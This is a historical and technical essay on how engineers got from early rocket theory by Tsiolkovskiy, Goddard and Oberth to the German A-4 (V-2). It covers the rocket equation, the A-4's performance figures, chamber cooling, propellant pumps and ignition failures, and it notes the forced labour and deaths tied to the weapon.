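# Engineering problems between rocket theory and the first long-range rockets

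## What rocket theory established and what a long-range rocket requires

A rocket moves forward by throwing part of its mass backward. A liquid-fuel rocket carries a fuel and an oxidizer (together, the propellants), burns them in a chamber and lets the hot gas escape through a nozzle. It needs no air to burn its fuel or to push against, so it can climb higher than balloons and aeroplanes. The mathematics of rocket flight was in print by 1903, but no large liquid-fuel rocket flew a long range until 3 October 1942, when a German A-4 came down in the Baltic Sea 190 km from its launch stand. Engineers first had to solve several problems. The chamber had to withstand the heat of combustion, the propellants had to enter it against high pressure, and the empty rocket had to weigh very little. The rocket also had to hold its direction and shut off its engine at the right speed with nobody on board.

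Hitler renamed the A-4 the V-2, "vengeance weapon 2", in September 1944. German troops then fired more than 3,000 of them at London, Antwerp and other targets, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Concentration-camp prisoners built about 6,000 in tunnels near Nordhausen, under conditions that the Deutsches Museum in Munich describes as inhumane. The attacks killed an estimated 9,000 people, and an estimated 12,000 prisoners and forced labourers died.

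### When the delay starts and when it ends

Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, wrote down the theory in 1898 and published it in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), though hardly anyone outside Russia read his work. In that paper, he calculated the speeds a rocket could reach on liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and admitted that the problem still needed "a thousand times more work than I have done".

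In the United States, the physicist Robert Goddard developed his own theory in 1912–13, tested parts of it with powder charges, and was much more optimistic about the work that remained. Goddard (1919) wrote in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* that his experiments "settle all the points upon which there could be reasonable doubt". He thought he needed only some preliminary trials before he could build a working apparatus.

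Hermann Oberth, from Romania, submitted his version of the theory to the University of Göttingen as a doctoral thesis in 1922. The professors dismissed it as utopian fantasy, according to *Die Rakete zu den Planetenräumen*, a note by the Eisenbibliothek, a Swiss library, on the book Oberth made from the thesis in 1923. Oberth began the book, *The Rocket into Planetary Space*, by claiming that existing science and technology already made it possible to build machines that could climb out of the atmosphere.

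The delay between published theory and October 1942 is 39, 23 or 19 years, depending on which author's work it is counted from. The 39-year figure measures how long a correct theory had been in print anywhere. The 19-year figure, counted from Oberth, is fairer to the people who built the A-4, since they could read him in German and had no translation of Tsiolkovskiy.

The end date is open to argument too. Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket on 16 March 1926, from his aunt's farm in Massachusetts. Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* records that it stayed up for 2.5 seconds and rose 12.5 metres. The flight showed that a liquid-fuel rocket could leave the ground, but it showed very little about range, because such a short flight barely tests the cooling of a chamber and doesn't require a guided path or a chosen final speed.

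The most useful end date is October 1942, when an A-4 made the first flight in which a single rocket overcame all the problems together. *Technical Data on the Development of the A4 V-2* (Schulze, 1965), a compilation from the programme's own papers, lists that flight as the "first full success", after two launches that fell within 9 km of the stand. Howard McCurdy of American University told SpaceNews that the A-4 was "the first real rocket". A later end date, September 1944, when the A-4 went into service, would mix engineering with factory production and with the priorities of Hitler, who took no real interest in the rocket until July 1943. The 1942 date slightly overstates what the engineers had achieved, because A-4s were still bursting in the air when the army began firing them at cities.

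### The rocket equation

Picture a rocket in empty space, far from any planet. Its mass at some instant is m. It throws a small mass of gas, dm, out of the nozzle at speed c relative to itself. That speed c is the exhaust velocity. Total momentum cannot change, so the rocket's small gain in speed, dv, has to balance what the gas carries off:

m dv = c dm

Dividing by m gives dv = c dm/m. Each kilogram of gas adds more speed than the one before it, because the rocket it pushes has become lighter. Adding up all these small gains, from the fuelled mass m₀ down to the mass m₁ that remains when the propellant is gone, gives the final speed:

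v = c ln(m₀/m₁)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and m₀/m₁ is the mass ratio. Tsiolkovskiy reached the same result in the same way, but wrote the mass ratio as 1 plus the ratio of the mass of "explosives" to the mass of everything else.

In empty space, the speed a rocket reaches does not depend on how fast or how evenly its propellant burns. Nor does it depend on size: a rocket ten times as heavy reaches the same speed if its propellant grows in proportion. The difficulty for a designer is that speed increases only with the logarithm of the mass ratio. Each doubling of the mass ratio adds the same amount, about 0.69 of the exhaust velocity, so the mass ratio required grows exponentially with the speed.

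Goddard expressed the same relation in terms of launch mass. For a given final speed, the required launch mass depends exponentially on exhaust velocity, and raising the exhaust velocity fivefold reduces that mass to its fifth root. He had measured ordinary powder rockets and found that their gas left at only about 1,000 feet per second (305 m/s) and that powder made up only a quarter or a fifth of their weight. To reach 2,400 m/s at that exhaust velocity, a rocket would need to weigh about 2,600 tonnes at launch for every tonne left at the end. With an exhaust velocity of 2,000 m/s, it would need to weigh 3.3 tonnes.

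Goddard also showed that a much higher exhaust velocity was possible. In 1916 he fired smokeless powder in strong steel chambers with smooth tapered nozzles and got just under 8,000 feet per second (about 2,440 m/s), slightly more than the A-4's exhaust velocity near the ground a quarter of a century later. But he estimated that even with all the superfluous metal cut away, the chambers would weigh at least 120 grams for each gram of powder and wadding. With a mass ratio barely above 1, a single shot would move the chamber at only about 20 m/s. His solution, on paper, was a mechanism that reloaded one chamber repeatedly.

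Tsiolkovskiy was also optimistic about exhaust velocity. He assumed that all the chemical energy of hydrogen and oxygen would turn into motion, which gave him 5,700 m/s. At that exhaust velocity, a rocket needs a mass ratio of only about 1.5 to reach 2,400 m/s. The rocket equation holds for both his exhaust velocity and the A-4's, but a rocket with his would be far easier to build.

### The A-4 in numbers

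The fullest early account in English came from a British engineer who had studied captured parts and wreckage. Perring (1945), in *The Mechanism of the German Rocket Bomb (“V2”)*, gave the launch weight as 12.5 tons, of which 69 per cent was propellant and 8 per cent payload. That left less than a quarter for the tanks, engine, structure and instruments. In round metric figures the A-4 weighed 12.5 tonnes fuelled, and 8.7 tonnes of that was diluted alcohol and liquid oxygen. So 3.8 tonnes remained at the end, and the mass ratio was 12.5/3.8, or about 3.3. With an exhaust velocity of 2,000 m/s:

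v = 2,000 × ln(3.3) ≈ 2,400 m/s

This is the ideal speed, which ignores gravity and air resistance. The real A-4 reached about 1,600 m/s, a third less, because both slowed it as it climbed.

Thrust, the force the engine exerts, equals the exhaust velocity times the mass of gas expelled each second. Perring put the A-4's propellant consumption at 275 lb (125 kg) a second. At an exhaust velocity of 2,000 m/s, that gives a thrust of 250,000 newtons, enough to hold up about 25 tonnes. A rocket launched vertically must produce more thrust than its own weight to leave the ground.

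Early liquid-fuel rockets had trouble lifting their own weight. In the 1962 paper *The German V-2*, Dornberger, the officer who had run the army's rocket programme, recalled that in 1931 a branch chief in the ordnance department reported that no liquid-fuel rocket could ever take off by itself. The branch chief had test results for a chamber that gave 60 lb of thrust but weighed 400 lb together with its tanks.

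The A-4's thrust was about twice its weight at launch, so half the thrust held the rocket up and only the other half accelerated it. Tsiolkovskiy had worked out this loss in 1903. In his extreme case, where thrust exactly equals weight, the rocket hangs in the air until its propellant runs out, then drops "like a stone". For a vertical climb, his correction subtracts the acceleration of gravity times the burning time. The A-4 burned for at most 65 seconds, so gravity reduces its speed by up to 640 m/s, from 2,400 m/s to about 1,760 m/s. Air resistance accounts for much of the rest of the loss.

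This calculation is rough. The A-4 tilted as it climbed, which reduced the loss to gravity, and its exhaust velocity rose as the outside pressure fell. However, the engine often stopped before the tanks were empty. These effects partly cancel, so the close agreement is due in part to luck.

A more careful calculation gives a loss of the same size. *Thrust and the rocket equation*, an online teaching example, uses numerical integration to simulate a vertical V-2 launch, with air that thins with altitude and drag that rises near the speed of sound. It assumes a higher exhaust velocity, about 2,450 m/s, so both its ideal speed (near 2,780 m/s) and its final speed (1,956 m/s) are higher than the real rocket's. The final speed is about 820 m/s below the ideal speed. Gravity accounts for nearly 590 m/s of that loss, and drag for the remaining 230 m/s or so.

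Once its engine stops, the rocket coasts like a thrown stone. *The A-4 Rocket*, an appendix to the British official history that draws on German sources, says that on a long-distance shot the engine stops about 32 km up and 24 km downrange, with the rocket tilted about 49 degrees from the vertical. From there, at 1,600 m/s, it would coast to a height of nearly 90 km and land about 315 km from its launch point, if one ignores air resistance on the way down. The appendix gives a maximum range of 200 to 220 miles, or 320 to 350 km.

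The engine's shutdown, called cut-off, therefore sets the range. Range grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a 0.1% error in speed changes the range by about 0.2%, or about half a kilometre on a shot of 250 km. The rocket gains speed fastest just before cut-off, when it is nearly empty. Its acceleration then is about five times gravity according to the German figures and about eight according to Perring's. At either rate, it gains 0.1% of its final speed in two or three hundredths of a second.

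### What Dornberger asked for in March 1936

Dornberger's superiors had given him no formal requirement for a long-range rocket. By his own account, he set one himself at the army's proving ground near Berlin, while he, Wernher von Braun and the designer Walter Riedel were trying to decide how big the test stands should be at a new research centre on the Baltic. He was an old artilleryman, and he took as his measure the Paris gun, the most famous long-range gun of the First World War, which had thrown 22 lb of explosive 78 miles. His rocket was to carry a hundred times as much explosive twice as far. It also had to be able to travel in one piece through villages by road and through railway tunnels.

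Most of the figures below are his own, recalled a quarter of a century later. The finished rocket's dimensions and explosive charge come from the appendix to the British official history.

| | Wanted in March 1936 | Available at the time | The A-4 as built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust | 55,000 lb for 65 seconds | 3,300 lb from the largest chamber | about 55,000 lb for up to 65 seconds |
| Explosive | 2,200 lb | 22 lb in the Paris gun's shell | about 1,650 lb |
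| Range | 156 miles (250 km) | 78 miles for the Paris gun; the army's own A-2 rocket had climbed about 1.5 miles | 200 to 220 miles |
| Accuracy | 0.3% of range | 4 to 5% for conventional guns | 74% of rockets inside an 18-mile target circle |
| Length | 42 feet at most | – | 46 feet |
| Width over fins | 9 feet at most | – | 11 feet 7 inches |

The finished rocket exceeded the specified range and met the specified thrust. It carried less explosive than required, was too long and too wide, and missed the accuracy requirement by a very large margin. Dornberger admitted the inaccuracy and blamed it on gyroscope drift.

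Dornberger's group quickly calculated the speed at cut-off from the range, getting 3,600 miles per hour or about 1,600 m/s, and worked out the thrust, burning time and mass ratio over the next few days. Theory made this part easy, but "with these calculations and considerations, troubles began", as Dornberger put it. The thrust had to grow almost seventeenfold. To produce the exhaust velocity, the chamber had to contain gas at some 3,000 degrees and about twenty times atmospheric pressure, by Perring's later figures, and the engineers ended up making it from mild steel. The engine had to cut off within a thousandth of the correct speed, and Dornberger wrote that nobody in the group knew what an accelerometer looked like. They were also planning a finned body that would fly at four and a half times the speed of sound, when the accepted view was that no such body could fly stably beyond the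 speed of sound.

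## What the theorists wrote about the engineering

Theorists had already published proposed solutions to most of the problems that troubled Dornberger's group in 1936. In 1903, Tsiolkovskiy suggested ways to cool the chamber and steer the rocket. These proposals alone do not show how far the theorists had worked out the engineering.

A writer can name a solution to the cooling problem just by suggesting a jacket of moving fluid around the chamber. Sizing the jacket requires calculating how much heat enters the wall each second and how much the fluid can carry away. That calculation may be wrong, but other people can check it. Showing that the jacket works requires building it, firing the engine and finding the wall intact.

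### Jackets, disks and rudders in 1903

In 1903, Tsiolkovskiy mostly named engineering solutions without working them out, and he wrote that he had not attempted to solve the practical problems.

His engine was a long flared tube inside a jacket of circulating liquid metal. The metal would carry heat from the narrow end, where the propellants burned, to the wide end, where the expanding gas had cooled. He thought part of the tube might still melt, and suggested lining it with carbon or tungsten. He also considered surrounding the jacket, or the tube itself, with the very cold propellants. That comes close to regenerative cooling, in which a propellant flows around the chamber before it burns. "Experience will show which is better," he wrote. He gave no figures for the heat or the flow, and did not say which metal he meant.

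He wrote even less about feeding the engine. Pumps would deliver liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen to the narrow end of the tube in a fixed ratio, but he did not consider the pressure they would have to overcome. He argued, correctly, that the tanks could be light, because liquids kept cold by their own evaporation put little pressure on the walls.

Tsiolkovskiy thought harder about direction. He saw that a hanging weight can't show the vertical in a rocket under power, because it lines up with the thrust whichever way the rocket is pointing. He proposed instead a magnetic needle, a lens that throws an image of the sun onto a sensitive spot, or a small chamber containing two disks that spin rapidly in different planes. The disks would hold the chamber's direction while the rocket turned around it. Springs between the chamber and the rocket would then trigger an electric current, which would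 shift a counterweight and turn the rocket back.

For steering, he listed rudders near the mouth of the tube, a swiveling mouth, and a plate in the exhaust to stop the rocket from rolling. The plate is an early form of the A-4's jet vanes, small heat-resistant rudders in the exhaust. But he did not say how fast the disks should spin, how far they would drift in a minute, or how quickly the counterweight had to move. He also described no instrument for measuring speed, which he needed less because he wanted to leave the Earth rather than hit a target.

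### The case for pumps, and a slip of a factor of ten

By the 1920s Tsiolkovskiy was putting numbers to some of these ideas. The posthumous collection *Works on Rocket Technology* (Tsiolkovskiy, 1947) includes a long article from 1926 and a booklet from 1927, "Cosmic Rocket. Experimental Preparation", in which he proposed an engine for ground tests.

Tsiolkovskiy's best piece of engineering is his argument for pumps, in the 1926 article. In an ordinary powder rocket the propellant burns inside its own container, so the container has to withstand the full pressure. He calculated that the container would weigh at least 30 times as much as its contents at 5,000 atmospheres, and 0.6 times as much at 100 atmospheres. Even at the lower pressure, a rocket consisting only of tank and propellant would have a mass ratio of about 2.7, whereas the A-4 had 3.3 with an engine and a warhead. He concluded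 that a rocket should store liquid propellants in unpressurized tanks and pump them into a small, strong chamber.

He then underestimated the pumping power by a factor of ten. He estimated that pumping half a kilogram a second against 100 atmospheres would take about 0.5 kW. Power is volume per second times pressure, so pumping half a litre a second against 10 million pascals takes 5 kW. In the 1927 booklet he wanted a flow of 0.3 kg a second and expected the pumps to need less than one horsepower. At the same pressure, they would need about 3 kW, or four horsepower.

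The mistake hardly matters at that size, because by his own figure an aeroplane engine gave at least one horsepower per kilogram. It would have mattered in a rocket the size of the A-4, where pumping 125 kg of propellant a second against about twenty atmospheres takes some 250 kW, or 340 horsepower, before any losses. At one horsepower per kilogram, the engine driving the pumps would weigh 340 kg, nearly a tenth of the A-4's 3.8-tonne mass without propellant.

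### An engine that fires 25 times a second

The engine in the 1927 booklet burns its fuel in separate explosions, up to 25 a second. A petrol motor drives two small pumps, one for liquid air or oxygen and one for a fuel such as petroleum. Each stroke pushes a dose of both liquids through valves into the divided inlet of the tube. The liquids pass through screens with slanting holes, mix and explode. The pressure jumps, perhaps to 3,000 atmospheres, and forces the valves shut. While they are shut, the piston only compresses the liquid or a springy link in the drive. Then the gas escapes, the pressure falls and the next dose enters.

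Tsiolkovskiy thought he could neglect the weight of the pumps because the engine pulses, so they deliver liquid only between explosions, when the pressure is low. Even at 1 kg a second, each stroke moves only 40 cubic centimetres. The valves, however, must hold back 3,000 atmospheres and reopen 25 times a second, and he gave no dimensions for them.

He calculated the tube's wall thickness for steel with a strength of about 6,000 atmospheres and a safety factor of six, and found that the wall had to be three times as thick as the tube's inner radius. A metre of such tube would weigh between 38 and 151 kg, depending on the bore. His arithmetic is right, but he used a formula for thin walls, which assumes that all the metal shares the load equally. In a thick wall, the innermost layer carries the most. The standard formula for thick cylinders puts the stress there at 3,400 atmospheres, so the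 real safety factor is below 1.8. Making the wall thicker would barely help, because the stress on the inner layer never falls below the pressure in the tube, and so a plain tube of that steel could not reach a safety factor of two at any thickness.

The tube also had to withstand between 17,500 and 175,000 explosions. He allowed 700 kg of propellant, which would last 700 to 7,000 seconds depending on the flow rate, with 25 explosions a second.

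### Whether the 1927 rocket could take off

Tsiolkovskiy's rocket weighs one tonne, including 700 kg of propellant, and he expected practical results from a propellant flow of 0.3 kg a second. He thought the exhaust velocity in air could not exceed 3 to 4 km/s, which gives a thrust of about 1,000 newtons. The full rocket weighs nearly 10,000 newtons, and even the 300 kg left after burning all the propellant weighs about three times the thrust, so it could never take off vertically. With a flow of 1 kg a second, which he called more than sufficient for flight beyond the atmosphere, it could not lift off until it had burned about 640 kg of propellant.

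He did not mean the rocket to rise vertically, which explains what looks like a blunder. A footnote to the figure of 0.3 kg a second cites the 1926 article, where nearly the same flow, 0.29 kg a second, goes with an acceleration of only a tenth of gravity. In that article, the rocket starts on a mountain runway that slopes by at most 10 to 20 degrees. A car brings it to between 40 and 100 m/s. It then flies like an aeroplane, held up by the air pressing on its underside.

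This works by his own formula, at least at first. At 100 m/s, a one-tonne body with an underside of 20 square metres has to tilt its nose up by 2.2 degrees to carry its weight. The tilt produces a backward force of about 4% of the weight. A thrust of 10% of the weight leaves about 6% to overcome the rest of the drag, climb and gain speed.

The scheme fails later in the flight. At an acceleration of a tenth of gravity, the rocket needs 8,000 seconds to reach orbital speed, about 8 km/s. In that time it covers 32,000 km, more than three-quarters of the way round the Earth, and the air has to support it for much of that distance. Tsiolkovskiy recognized that dense air causes too much drag and that very thin air cannot support the rocket's weight.

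So the figure of 0.3 kg a second makes sense for the start of a rocket aeroplane's flight, but not for a rocket that climbs off a stand, as the A-4 did with a thrust of twice its weight. The booklet is also inconsistent on this point, because elsewhere in it he called for an average force of one tonne on the base of the tube, which would need a flow of nearly 3 kg a second.

### A tube that may burn a little

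In the booklet's cooling arrangement, the fuel tank surrounds the tube and the oxygen tank surrounds the fuel tank. A German critic, Lademann, had objected that iron is unsuitable at the temperature of liquid air. Tsiolkovskiy replied in an appendix to the booklet that the tube need not get so cold. It was enough that the tube did not melt or burn, the petroleum did not boil and the liquid air did not evaporate too quickly.

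Those are the right conditions, but he did not check any of them by calculation. A flow of 0.3 kg a second releases about 3 megawatts, based on a figure he gave elsewhere for petrol and oxygen. About a quarter of the flow is fuel. If only 1% of the heat entered the wall, the fuel flowing past would warm by about 200 degrees. The engine's survival depended on whether the real share was 1% or 5%, and he did not estimate it. Benzol, one of the fuels he suggested, also freezes at about 5 °C, so it could solidify in a tank surrounded by liquid air.

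Tsiolkovskiy expected ordinary steel to be good enough for the first trials. He based this on welding, where an acetylene torch does not melt an iron plate if water cools the other side. If the hottest part burned slightly, he wrote, "no harm would be done", because the wall was thickest there. But he had calculated that thickness from the strength of cold steel.

His metal rudders were safe only because he assumed an enormous pressure. He expected the gas to leave the tube at 300 to 600 °C, which is reasonable if it expands from 3,000 atmospheres. Gas that starts at about 3,000 degrees and only twenty atmospheres, as in the A-4, cools much less and leaves at roughly 1,500 to 1,700 °C, which is above the 1,200 to 1,300 °C he gave as the melting point of steel.

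The test plan is the most practical part of the booklet. He planned to hang the engine from a cable at its centre of gravity, measure the pull with a dynamometer and then try the rudders. The first trial would be about ten explosions, with water cooling, and he would inspect the tube after every run. Later he would put the machine on wheels, then perhaps on a lake, and finally give it wings. He never carried the plan out. Two years later, aged 72, he wrote that he had done no experiments for a long time. He added that enthusiasts "would fall back in horror" if they knew all the difficulties.

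### What Goddard tested and what he took for granted

Goddard did run experiments, and his 1919 paper describes one careful set. He had measured very high exhaust velocities in air, but the gas could have been partly pushing against the air. To test this, he hung the steel chamber from a spring inside a pipe that led into a large tank, pumped out at least 99% of the air, and fired the charge electrically. A stylus recorded the recoil on smoked glass. Gas bouncing back off the bottom of the tank could have exaggerated the recoil, so he packed the tank with wire fencing to break up the jet, repeated the shots in a ring-shaped tank, and measured the rebound, which came to less than 1% of the momentum. The gas generally left faster than it had in air, and his highest dependable figure was 2,340 m/s.

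Goddard treated the rest of the rocket with less care. The whole design depended on his reloading mechanism, which he called "self-evidently operative" and thought needed no experiments. In his calculations, he assumed that all but a fifteenth of the mass thrown off would be propellant.

One of his own examples, a 10 lb rocket that fires 2-ounce charges eight times a second, shows how much he was assuming. His lightest chamber design of 1916 weighed 120 times as much as its charge, so this rocket's chamber would weigh 15 lb, more than the whole rocket. In notes added before publication he reported lighter chambers, the best of them 22 times the weight of the charge, or 2.75 lb for this rocket. By the end of the war he had an apparatus that fired a few cartridges and flew straight. He wrote that the remaining work was to adapt it for "a large proportionate weight of propellant", which means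 he still lacked the high mass ratio that his calculations depended on.

He dismissed heating in a similar way. Two photographs had accidentally caught the flash reflected in the nozzle, which looked motionless, so the shot must have been very short. He inferred that he could fire many charges in quick succession "without serious heating". Later trials supported him, but an engine that burns continuously for a minute, like the A-4's, heats its wall without pause.

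Goddard wrote almost nothing about control. He said a gyroscope would stop the head of the rocket from rotating and referred the reader to a patent for details. He proposed hitting the dark side of the Moon with flash powder but gave no method for aiming the rocket. He did test from 2.24 miles away how small a flash the eye could see, scale the result up to a launch weight of 8 or 10 tons, and put the chance of a collision with a meteor at about one in 80 million.

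Goddard discussed liquid propellants only in an endnote. He calculated that hydrogen and oxygen would produce a velocity of up to 11,900 feet per second (3,630 m/s). He wrote that they would have several advantages "except for difficulties of application", but did not mention pumps.

### Oberth's reservations

Oberth came closest to the A-4's design. For part of his rocket he chose alcohol and liquid oxygen, the propellants the A-4 later burned, and he was willing to accept a lower exhaust velocity to get a better mass ratio.

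The introduction to Oberth's 1923 book is more cautious than its opening claim that existing technology was good enough to build the rockets he proposed. He wrote that he wanted to prove such machines possible, without describing any particular one in full. He had a sound way to check performance, which was to assume the least favourable exhaust velocity. If the rocket still reached the required height, a real one would too. This method could not show whether the chamber would melt. He passed quickly over technical problems "the solution of which no one doubts", and held back some promising solutions because he had no legal protection for them, so he may have had ideas about problems the book doesn't address.

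He wrote that he had considered every detail and found no insurmountable difficulties. But he did not regard all his arrangements as final, and he predicted that some questions would need basic research and experiments "lasting perhaps years", which proved to be the most accurate forecast in these texts.

He also wrote an addendum comparing his results with Goddard's. Goddard had tested powder charges, and the liquid engines Oberth was proposing still needed years of experiments. *Oberth's Appreciation of Goddard's Rocket Inventions* therefore overstates the case when it calls the addendum proof that rocketry had reached the point where investigation could become reality. Oberth's later *Wege zur Raumschiffahrt* (1929) filled 423 pages, with one part on physical and technical questions and another on construction.

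### Problem by problem

The table grades Tsiolkovskiy's and Goddard's texts on the problems the A-4's builders faced, and on exhaust velocity for comparison. Oberth has no column because the verdict in his introduction covers the machine as a whole.

| Problem | Tsiolkovskiy, 1903 | Tsiolkovskiy, 1926–27 | Goddard, 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust velocity | Sized, too high | Sized | Tested, with powder |
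| Cooling the chamber | Named | Named | Tested, for a few powder charges |
| Feeding the propellants | Named | Sized, with a tenth of the power needed | Tested, for a few cartridges; pumps not mentioned |
| Keeping the empty rocket light | Named | Sized | Sized, but not yet achieved |
| Sensing direction | Named | Named | Named |
| Measuring speed for cut-off | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
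| Steering | Named | Named, with a test plan | Not mentioned |

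## Burning the propellants without melting the chamber

Tsiolkovskiy never worked out how much heat his cooling jacket would have to carry away. In the A-4, this was about 1% of the heat of combustion. Even that was hard to handle, because much of it entered the wall in a few small areas and most changes that made the exhaust faster also made the wall hotter.

### Why better burning makes cooling harder

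Exhaust velocity depends on how hot the gas is when it enters the nozzle. Fuel that leaves the chamber unburned adds very little thrust. The A-4's propellants spent about five thousandths of a second in the chamber, judging by its size and the flow through it. In that time the two liquids had to break into droplets, evaporate, mix and burn. Finer sprays speed this up because smaller droplets evaporate faster.

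Faster burning also brings the flame closer to the metal. In 1945 Allied officers questioned about 40 engineers from Peenemünde, the army's research centre on the Baltic. Gollin's *Rockets and Guided Missiles* records their answers. Von Braun said the flame began at or just inside the mouths of the burner cups, the small mixing chambers at the head of the engine. He agreed that this might burn the head, but said that a flame further away would make combustion less efficient and reduce the engine's performance.

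Poor mixing protects the wall to some extent, because it leaves streaks of cool, unburned fuel beside the metal. Improving the sprays removes that protection. The Peenemünde group compromised, and Schilling, who ran the experimental work, said that for practical purposes they accepted 15% less than the theoretical performance. By the rocket equation, a 15% loss of exhaust velocity reduces the rocket's ideal speed by 15%.

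### How much heat the A-4's jacket carried away

Once a cooled chamber has reached a steady temperature, the coolant removes heat as fast as the gas supplies it:

qA = ṁsΔT

Here q is the heat flux (the heat that enters each square metre of wall per second) and A is the area of the wall. The coolant flow, ṁ, is in kilograms per second, s is the coolant's specific heat (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree) and ΔT is its rise in temperature.

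The engineers gave their interrogators the temperature rise but no heat flux, so the calculation has to run backwards. One of them, Hoffmann, said that the engine burned 60 kg of alcohol a second, and that the alcohol entered the jacket at 10 °C and left it at 40 °C. The specific heat of the A-4's fuel, three parts alcohol to one part water, is about 3,000 joules per kilogram per degree. That gives

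60 × 3,000 × 30 = 5.4 million watts,

or 5.4 megawatts. Another engineer, Lindenberg, put the temperature rise at 40 to 60 degrees, which would mean 7 to 11 megawatts. Perring gave the chamber's diameter as 0.95 m, the throat's as 0.40 m and the nozzle exit's as 0.73 m, which makes the inner wall about 4 square metres. The average heat flux was therefore somewhere between 1.4 and 2.7 megawatts per square metre, roughly twenty to thirty-five times that of a kitchen hotplate at full power.

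The alcohol and oxygen released about 900 megawatts of heat, of which the jacket absorbed between 0.6% and 1.2%. At 1%, the absorbed heat warmed the A-4's fuel by about 50 degrees. This was a quarter of the rise in Tsiolkovskiy's 1927 engine, because fuel made up more of the A-4's propellant flow and contained water, which raised its specific heat.

On average, the A-4's coolant stayed well below its boiling point. But some places were in more danger than others, especially the throat, where all the gas passes through the narrowest opening. According to the formula engineers commonly use today, the heat flux there is four to five times that in the widest part of the chamber.

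Heat crosses a steel wall only if the inner face is hotter than the outer one, and at 2 megawatts per square metre the difference is about 50 degrees for every millimetre of steel. A thicker wall therefore has a hotter inner face, so in a cooled engine the extra metal that Tsiolkovskiy relied on at the hottest point makes the wall more likely to burn.

At that flux, an uncooled steel wall 4 mm thick would warm by about 100 degrees a second. In less than ten seconds it would pass 950 °C, the highest temperature Perring inferred from captured A-4 chambers. An uncooled motor can therefore appear to work if it fires for only a few seconds.

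### Whether small chambers are harder to cool

The heat balance suggests that small engines are harder to cool than large ones. Droplets need a certain time to burn, so a chamber's volume has to grow in proportion to the propellant flow. Its wall area grows more slowly, as the two-thirds power of the volume. A small engine therefore has more wall to cool for each kilogram of coolant.

In 1936, Dornberger's group faced a step from 1.5 to 25 tonnes of thrust, which multiplies the coolant flow by almost 17 but the wall area by only 6.5. At the same heat flux, the coolant in the smaller engine would therefore warm about two and a half times as much as the A-4's. The A-4's coolant warmed by 30 to 60 degrees, so the smaller engine's would warm by 75 to 150.

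The engineers' own experience was different. Haller told the interrogators that relatively small chambers could burn 95% alcohol and needed no film of fuel on the wall, whereas 95% alcohol made large chambers too hot. (Elsewhere in Gollin he appears to say that chambers of up to a tonne do need such cooling, which may be a typing error.)

The scaling rule's arithmetic is sound, but it was a poor guide to which engines would give trouble. This was partly because the large engine's designers raised the pressure as well as the size, and heat flux rises almost in proportion to pressure. A deeper body of hot gas also radiates more heat. The rule predicts only the coolant's average temperature, while a chamber fails at its hottest spot.

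### Jackets that several people invented separately

Goddard tested a motor with a cooling jacket in 1923 and then abandoned it, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Jimmy Wyld, the Young Genius Who Jump-Started the U.S. Rocket Business*. In his later engines he protected the wall mainly from the inside, by letting some of the petrol run along it as a film. Both of the A-4's cooling methods had therefore been tried in the United States before the A-4 existed. But Goddard was so secretive that American amateurs working on the same problem did not know what he had tried.

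The amateurs relied on quick tests of small motors. In Berlin, the Society for Space Travel, whose members included the young von Braun, had made 279 engine tests and 87 launches by the end of 1931 (McCutcheon, 2020, *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*). Burned-through chambers were common in such work. In 1938 the American Rocket Society still had tiny motors that overheated within seconds and sometimes exploded.

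In the Soviet Union, two engineers fired cooled engines in 1933. Fridrikh Tsander's OR-2 burned petrol and liquid oxygen and was meant to give 50 kg of thrust. Oxygen cooled its chamber and water cooled its nozzle. Tsander died within days of its first firings that March. Valentin Glushko's much stronger ORM-52 burned nitric acid and kerosene, gave 250 to 300 kg of thrust, and was cooled by one of its propellants flowing around the nozzle.

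The German army's first rocket, the A-1, dates from the same period. Its engine gave 300 kg of thrust for 16 seconds and used its fuel as the coolant. McCutcheon credits the design to Arthur Rudolph, who worked alongside Walter Riedel. Rudolph placed the engine inside the fuel tank to help keep it cool, much as Tsiolkovskiy had proposed in 1927.

Eugen Sänger, an Austrian engineer, tested small motors with about 25 kg of thrust in Vienna in 1933 and 1934. He cooled them by forcing the fuel at high pressure through passages round the chamber before burning it. Some runs lasted many minutes, which is strong evidence that the cooling worked. A thin metal wall reaches its final temperature within seconds, so one that survives the first half-minute will probably last until the fuel runs out. But tests of such small motors, with propellants supplied by equipment on the ground, could not show how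 to build an engine a thousand times as powerful that had to fly.

James Wyld, a young mechanical engineer in New York, worked out his own version in the winter of 1935–36. He had learned German and French to read the European rocket literature, but did not know that others had already used the same method. He calculated the heat flow and exhaust velocity, then made the motor, which weighed about two pounds, on a small lathe in his flat.

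On 10 December 1938 Wyld fired his motor on the American Rocket Society's portable test stand in New Rochelle, and afterwards found the metal "perfectly untouched". He did not test it again until the summer of 1941, partly because he had trouble finding steady work. In the last of the 1941 tests it gave 135 lb of thrust (61 kg) for 45 seconds. Wyld and three other members of the society then founded Reaction Motors, which later built the engine for the Bell X-1, the first aircraft to fly faster than sound.

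At least six people or groups had tested cooled engines by the end of 1938, so inventing the cooling jacket was not the main obstacle. By December 1937 the German army's A-3 had a jacketed engine that produced 1.5 tonnes of thrust for 45 seconds, about 25 times the thrust of Wyld's motor. Engineers still had to raise the thrust to 25 tonnes while keeping combustion under control.

### The Kummersdorf explosion

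The army lost its first engine in this programme to delayed ignition rather than melting. On 21 December 1932, at the Kummersdorf proving ground near Berlin, an explosive mixture of propellants built up in the A-1's chamber for about half a second before it ignited and destroyed the rocket.

Schulze lists this as a static firing, with the rocket held down, while McCutcheon describes it as a launch attempt. Schulze is probably right. He worked from the programme's own papers, which also record that no A-1 was ever launched, and McCutcheon cites him as a source.

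If ignition is half a second late, enough propellant can collect in the chamber to do a great deal of damage. An engine with 300 kg of thrust burns about 1.5 kg of propellant a second, so at full flow about 0.7 kg would collect. That much alcohol and oxygen holds slightly more energy than a kilogram of TNT. The A-4 burned over 80 times as much each second, so the same delay at full flow would have left more than 60 kg in its chamber.

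The A-4's builders avoided this by starting the engine in two steps. They lit a firework in the chamber and opened the main valves slightly, so that a small flow of propellants ran in, driven by the weight of the alcohol and slight pressure in the oxygen tank. Estimates of this flow range from 7 to 15 kg a second. The operator watched the flame for five or six seconds and started the pumps only when he was sure it was burning properly. If all the burner cups lit together there was no shock, but if some lit late there was a moderate bang. Starting could still fail dangerously, and Schulze's launch list records an A-4 that exploded on its launcher during ignition on 7 January 1943.

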